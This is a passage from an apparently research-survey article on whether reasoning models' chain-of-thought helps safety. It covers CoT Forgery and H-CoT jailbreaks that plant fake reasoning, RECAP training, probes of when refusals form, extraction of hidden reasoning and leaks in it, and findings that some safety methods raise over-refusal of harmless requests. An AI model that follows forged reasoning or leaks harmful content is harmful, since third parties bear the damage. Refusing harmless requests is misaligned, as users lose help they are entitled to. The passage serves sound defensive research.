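The CoT Forgery results conflict with one of Kuo and colleagues' findings. They found that a false claim that a request complied with policy failed against o1, and only imitated execution steps got through. CoT Forgery also relies on false justification, but it worked on o4-mini and gpt-oss, which had the same kind of safety training as o1. The absurd forgeries are especially hard to reconcile with Kuo and colleagues' explanation that o1 noticed a conflict with its policy, because a model that notices such conflicts should easily reject a justification based on the user's clothes.

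No study appears to have tried both kinds of text on the same model, so the possible reasons are inferences. One possible reason is that a justification modelled on summaries of o1's reasoning sounded too little like the real reasoning, as the rewritten forgeries did. But Kuo and colleagues' execution steps drew on the same summaries and worked, so style can't be the whole explanation. Their justification was also a short claim, while a second model wrote each forgery at paragraph length for a particular request. The requests differed as well.

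It is also possible that o1 was better at this check than the smaller o4-mini and gpt-oss models. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking didn't reject the false justifications either, which makes o1 look like the exception.

### Can training close the gap?

Developers usually respond to a new attack with more training, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. Ye and colleagues expect further safety training to teach models to recognise CoT Forgery, as it has with older jailbreaks, but they say this would leave the underlying confusion in place. A model that can't tell forged reasoning from its own would have to discount both, which would make its own reasoning less useful and a less reliable guide to what it does next.

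The results on the GPT-5 series partly support the developers' view. OpenAI gave these models additional safety training, and the forgeries succeeded much less often on them than on o4-mini. Yet even the lowest success rate, 17%, is far above the 0–4% without the attack. The forgeries may also have matched GPT-5's style less well, because OpenAI hides the model's raw reasoning and the team used a shared set of style samples for most models. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from training.

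Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), working mainly at Meta, tested this more directly in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*. They found that models tend to continue whatever reasoning they start from, even when it is unsafe. Their method, RECAP, inserts flawed reasoning at the start of the model's chain-of-thought during reinforcement learning. The inserted reasoning is unsafe for harmful requests and leads to an unnecessary refusal for harmless ones. The reward depends on the final answer, so the model has to learn to abandon the flawed start. The team compared RECAP with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same data, using two open models derived from DeepSeek-R1.

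| Test (scores out of 100, higher is better) | Llama-8B, ordinary | Llama-8B, RECAP | Qwen-14B, ordinary | Qwen-14B, RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers with flawed reasoning planted | 79.2 | 98.7 | 80.5 | 98.1 |
| Safe answers to WildJailbreak attacks | 72.9 | 88.8 | 77.6 | 91.7 |
| Helpful answers to harmless XSTest prompts | 78.0 | 91.9 | 96.8 | 96.8 |
| Correct answers on MATH-500 | 82.2 | 83.6 | 88.8 | 90.0 |

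The gains extended to jailbreaks with no planted reasoning, and over-refusal didn't increase. Safety also held at 96–98% when the researchers replaced the entire chain-of-thought with flawed reasoning, a test they call "full CoT hijacking" (unrelated to CoT Hijacking). When they planted safe reasoning during training instead of flawed reasoning, the model did worse than with ordinary training, apparently because it could earn its reward by following the planted reasoning.

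These results partly answer the objection that training would make reasoning less useful. The models learned to question their starting reasoning and got no worse at mathematics. But the study didn't measure whether their reasoning remained a reliable guide to their behaviour. The team also planted the flaws in the model's own reasoning, whereas CoT Forgery puts flawed reasoning in a user's message or a web page. RECAP may help against such forgeries because it trains a model to recover from bad reasoning whatever its source, but the team didn't test this. The *Self-ReSET* test with H-CoT's prompts comes closer to doing so.

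Training against one kind of imitation may not protect against another. Edelman and colleagues trained one version of Qwen3.5-27B to resist text that misleads by its wording, and another to resist text that misleads by fake formatting. Each version did very well on new examples of the kind it had trained on. Training on fake formatting gave no protection against misleading wording, and training on wording gave only a little against some kinds of fake formatting. The team also proposes a detector. The software that runs a model always has a record of where each passage came from, and the detector compares that record with the role the model has assigned to the passage, as measured by a probe. In their tests, the detector separated clean inputs from attacks almost perfectly, but it requires access to the model's internals, which developers have and outside users of closed models don't.

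Published tests of CoT Forgery and CoT Hijacking on closed models appear to include none newer than the GPT-5 series of August 2025. Open models have been tested more recently. *BRAINWASHEDLLM* (Poorghaffar Aghdam, Yıldırım and Sav, 2026) placed generated reasoning where a model's own reasoning begins, and got harmful answers from four open models for 74–98% of requests within five tries. It excluded models that hide their reasoning, because outsiders can't insert text into it.

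Researchers have mostly tested the newer closed models with other attacks. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three recent Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests, using methods that neither imitate nor pad reasoning. The two methods used on all three models had a success rate of 5.8% against Claude Opus 4.8, 2.7% against Fable 5 and 8.2% against Fable 5.1, the newest. A stronger attacking model may explain part of the 8.2% rate, but the results give little reason to assume that a newer model will resist an untested attack better than its predecessor.

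## Where the two sides part: what the reasoning does, and who can see it

OpenAI's argument depends on the assumption that a model uses its chain-of-thought to decide whether to refuse. The attack papers rely on much the same assumption, because imitating or padding the reasoning would achieve little if the reasoning didn't influence the answer. Researchers can test this on open models by stopping the reasoning partway, replacing it or switching it off.

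### Does the written reasoning make the decision?

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, found that they could often predict, before a model had written any reasoning, whether its final answer would be a refusal. They gave Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and gpt-oss-20b 2,500 harmful requests and several thousand harmless ones of a kind that models tend to refuse. They then trained a probe to make this prediction from the model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning.

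They scored the probe by AUROC, the chance that it gives a higher score to a random request the model went on to refuse than to a random one it went on to answer. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1. The probe scored between 0.84 and 0.95. A second probe that used only the first word of the reasoning did little better than guessing, so the information was in the model's internal state, not in the word itself. That information appeared mainly at the end of the prompt, just before the reasoning began.

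The probe's accuracy in telling refusal from compliance was between 76% and 88%, averaged over the two outcomes. The reasoning could still have settled the cases the probe got wrong, which were roughly one in eight to one in four.

The team next cut chains-of-thought short and sampled eight answers from each shortened version. They measured disagreement among the answers as 4*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the share of refusals. This is 1 when the answers split evenly and 0 when they all agree. The average was below 0.2 for every model once the first 20% of the reasoning was in place. A split of 95 to 5 would give 0.19, so the outcome rarely changed after that point. Ri and colleagues conclude that the reasoning largely serves as "post-hoc rationalization".

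That conclusion is stronger than this test supports. The measure compares answers with the same opening. If one opening always led to refusal and another always led to compliance, the score would still be zero, even though the opening determined the outcome.

#### Comparing different chains-of-thought for the same request

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2026) compares how much a model's compliance varies across all its answers to a request with how much it varies among answers that follow the same chain-of-thought. The study used 1,946 harmful and borderline requests, plus 500 more borderline ones for this comparison. Four open models each wrote five chains-of-thought per request and five answers per chain. An automated judge scored each answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance).

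| Model | Standard deviation of scores, same request | Standard deviation, same request and same reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Five answers usually vary less than twenty-five, which explains some of the drop but can't explain a fifteenfold drop for gpt-oss-20b. Differences between the chains-of-thought the model wrote accounted for nearly all of the variation in its answers. But its answers varied little overall, because it refused most requests whatever its chain-of-thought.

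Yamaguchi and colleagues had two of the models continue from successively longer parts of a chain-of-thought to find where the decision forms. In the distilled Llama model, which learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1's output, the first sentence often determined the outcome. For one request, two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average scores of 0.98 and 0.00. The same two sentences had a similar effect on the other distilled DeepSeek model. In gpt-oss-20b, the outcome emerged gradually during the reasoning.

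This part of the study used 32 requests per model. The team chose them from requests where different chains-of-thought had led to different outcomes, so the results can show how reasoning decides an outcome but not how often it does.

Ri and colleagues took 500 requests at random from their harmful and harmless sets and had other language models label each sentence of the reasoning as leaning towards refusal, towards compliance or neither. Only 15–34% of the chains-of-thought changed direction, and 71–92% of those changes had no significant effect on the answer. The rest nearly always moved the answer in the direction the text implied.

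The two studies are therefore easier to reconcile than their conclusions suggest. For most requests, the outcome is nearly settled before the reasoning starts or soon after. For a minority, it depends on what the model writes and, in some models, on chance variation in the first sentence. Most of Ri and colleagues' harmful requests already used jailbreak-style wording, but neither team tested attacks that imitate or pad reasoning, which might make the outcome uncertain in cases where it would otherwise be nearly settled.

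In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) altered the internal state of the distilled Llama model to push it towards compliance. This reversed 39% of refusals when they kept the original reasoning and 70% when they removed it, so the written reasoning was helping to maintain the refusals. When the model rewrote its reasoning under the same push, 94% of refusals reversed, and the rewritten text preserved 48% of that effect after the push stopped. This suggests that the text of the reasoning can sustain either refusal or compliance, as the attack papers argue, at least in a model whose refusals seem unusually sensitive to wording.

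Models can also make early decisions about things other than refusal, such as whether to use a tool. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, could sometimes predict that choice before the model had written any reasoning. When they altered the model's internal state to change the choice, the reasoning often justified the new one.

#### Switching the reasoning off

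Ri and colleagues also ran each model with and without reasoning, 32 times per request. This isolates the effect of reasoning better than comparing o1 with GPT-4o, because the model and its training stay the same. Turning reasoning on left the majority outcome unchanged for 70–97% of requests. Where the outcome did change, no model improved on both harmful compliance and over-refusal. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning tended to comply more with both harmful and harmless requests, while gpt-oss-20b tended to refuse more of both.

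OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b by deliberative alignment, and the model refuses more harmful requests when it reasons, which fits the company's account. But it also refuses more harmless requests, which doesn't fit, and o1 showed no such increase over GPT-4o. gpt-oss-20b is much smaller than the models OpenAI sells, and a model trained to reason may behave oddly when it can't. Even so, the test shows that reasoning can make a model more cautious without making it better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

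Methods meant to encourage safety reasoning often had the same result. A short safety reminder at the start of Olmo-3-7B-Think's reasoning cut its compliance with harmful requests from 71% to 31% but raised its over-refusal from 21% to 49%. A training method called ThinkSafe cut Qwen3-8B's compliance from 87% to 31% but raised its over-refusal from 6% to 45%. RECAP, which trains models to recover from flawed reasoning, improved safety without more over-refusal in its developers' own tests, but Ri and colleagues did not include it.

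### Does longer reasoning help?

Zaremba and colleagues found that longer reasoning helped o1-preview and o1-mini on tasks with clear rules, but not reliably on reworded requests for harmful information. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found the same pattern in 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They set the length of the reasoning, from 100 to 16,000 tokens, by cutting it off at the limit or prompting the model to continue if it stopped early.

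The share of planted instructions that QwQ-32B ignored in prompt injection attacks rose from about 35% to about 75%, and its success rate in protecting a secret in its instructions rose from about 60% to 80%. The models' refusal rates on harmful requests hardly changed. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70% at every reasoning length.

Wu and colleagues attribute the gains to their prompts, which told the model explicitly what to ignore or protect. With more room to reason, the model was more likely to recognise that instruction and follow it. A harmful request comes with no such instruction, and the model may have to judge whether to answer it.

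Other results on harmful requests are mixed. When Ri and colleagues varied the length of the reasoning, three of their models tended to comply more as their reasoning got longer, while gpt-oss-20b complied less but also refused more harmless requests. Forcing the models to keep reasoning past the point where they would normally stop changed little. These results fit the idea, raised by Zhao and colleagues' tests on s1-32B, that the effect of extra reasoning depends on a model's safety training. No study appears to have varied both reasoning length and safety training together on otherwise identical language models.

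In *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (accepted at ICLR 2026), McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) offer the more specific hypothesis that extra computation protects a model more when the parts of an attack resemble its training data. In their view, a model has to understand an attacked input well enough to follow its instructions before thinking longer can help it obey a safety rule. Models that already resist attacks should therefore gain the most.

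They tested this on models that handle images as well as text. One test used 200 pictures that attackers had subtly altered to cause misclassification. The three smaller models in that test had received different amounts of adversarial training.

| Model | Adversarial training | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | Light | 56.0% | 65.5% |
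| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | Extensive | 62.0% | 73.0% |

The gains grow in the predicted order, but with only 200 pictures the differences could be due to chance. A stronger attack, which adjusted the picture step by step using the model's internals, separated the models more clearly. Repeating a defensive instruction five times in the prompt raised the average number of steps the attacker needed from 25 to 63 against Delta2, but only from 6 to 7 against LLaVA-v1.5. However, the extra computation in that test came from a longer prompt, not from reasoning. In a third test, a reasoning model built on gpt-oss-20b gained significantly from thousands of tokens of reasoning only after the team had adversarially trained its image-processing component.

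None of these tests involved harmful requests in text, so the hypothesis remains a conjecture for jailbreaks. If it holds for them, longer reasoning can't replace training on known attacks, although Zaremba and colleagues had presented that possibility as its appeal. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* recommends combining the two, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra.

### Does hiding the reasoning help?

Developers might hide a chain-of-thought for safety because it may contain forbidden material that the answer leaves out, or because it may give attackers a style to imitate. Hiding it works much better against the first problem than the second.

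Wu and colleagues studied the first by judging the reasoning instead of the answer, and found that longer reasoning no longer helped. In prompt-injection tests, R1-Qwen-14B's reasoning was free of the planted instruction about 90% of the time at 100 tokens, but less than 20% of the time at 16,000. On harmful requests, the decline across models was smaller, between 20% and 40%.

They explain the trend with a simple bound. Suppose that every token has at least a probability *p* of being harmful, given that none has been so far. The chance that *L* tokens in a row are all harmless is then at most (1 − *p*)^*L*, so

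*P*(at least one harmful token) ≥ 1 − (1 − *p*)^*L*

With *p* = 0.0001, or one in ten thousand, the bound is about 1% at 100 tokens, 9.5% at 1,000 and 80% at 16,000.

The calculation assumes that the risk never falls below *p*. Once a model reaches a refusal, it may spend the rest of its reasoning on wording that refusal, with almost no risk of writing anything harmful. A longer chain-of-thought can't reduce the chance that harmful text has appeared somewhere in it, but that chance may level off well below 100%. The bound also counts single tokens, and one forbidden word falls far short of usable instructions. It applies to the reasoning and not to the answer, so extra tokens can make the answer safer while making the reasoning riskier to show.

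How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. Wu and colleagues point out that someone who plants an instruction in a web page usually cares about the model's final output, so the steepest decline they found has little practical importance. But an attacker who wants a secret or dangerous instructions can use them whether they appear in the reasoning or in the final output.

Tests of actual disclosure support hiding the reasoning in those cases. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) reports that three chat services with visible reasoning, from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, sometimes refused a harmful request but revealed the requested information in their reasoning. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) reports a similar problem with private records. Turning reasoning on reduced leaks in Qwen3 8B's answers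 from 55% to 42%, but 65% of replies exposed records when the reasoning was counted too. Telling models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning made no significant difference.

Hiding the reasoning does much less to stop imitation. H-CoT worked on o3-mini even though Kuo and colleagues couldn't see its reasoning and had to reuse text prepared from o1's. An attacker needs only one model that shows its reasoning in a similar style, and many open models now show theirs in full. Hiding o1's reasoning as well might have made the original attack harder to develop, but no one tested that. If role confusion explains such attacks, the weakness is in how the model treats text that sounds like its own, which hiding the reasoning doesn't change.

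Hidden reasoning can also do damage without anyone reading it, because some models call tools while they reason, for example to search the web or send a message. Wu and colleagues simulated this by telling open models that they could make such calls. Phi-4-reasoning avoided unsafe calls in every test with 100 tokens of reasoning, but in only about 87% of tests with 8,000. The models had no real tools, so the result is preliminary.

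Hidden reasoning does not always stay hidden, either. Wu and colleagues cite a public competition in which participants extracted the reasoning of o1-preview and o1-mini at least ten times each in fewer than 8,000 attempts. That rate is low, but *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) describes a more serious weakness. Its proof of concept recovered harmful information from Claude Opus 4.8's hidden reasoning when the visible answer was harmless.

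Developers are wary of training a model never to think about harmful topics because, as *Stealing Reasoning Traces* explains, penalising what a model writes in its reasoning could make that reasoning less useful for monitoring the model. They therefore have a reason to restrict the reasoning less than the answer, which makes the reasoning riskier to publish.

A developer that hides its model's reasoning from users can still search it for signs of an attack or of misconduct by the model. But users can't check how the model reached an answer, and outside researchers have to work from summaries or from open models. Companies also hide reasoning to stop rivals from training models on it. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026) casts doubt on how well this works, since its experiments produced useful training material from a model's answers alone.

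Developers can screen the reasoning and show users what passes, much as OpenAI does with its summaries, so that users lose less than if all of it were hidden. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production* concludes that filters must cover both the reasoning and the answer. Such a filter addresses leaks, but an attacker can still learn the model's style from a harmless summary, as Kuo and colleagues did from o1's summaries.
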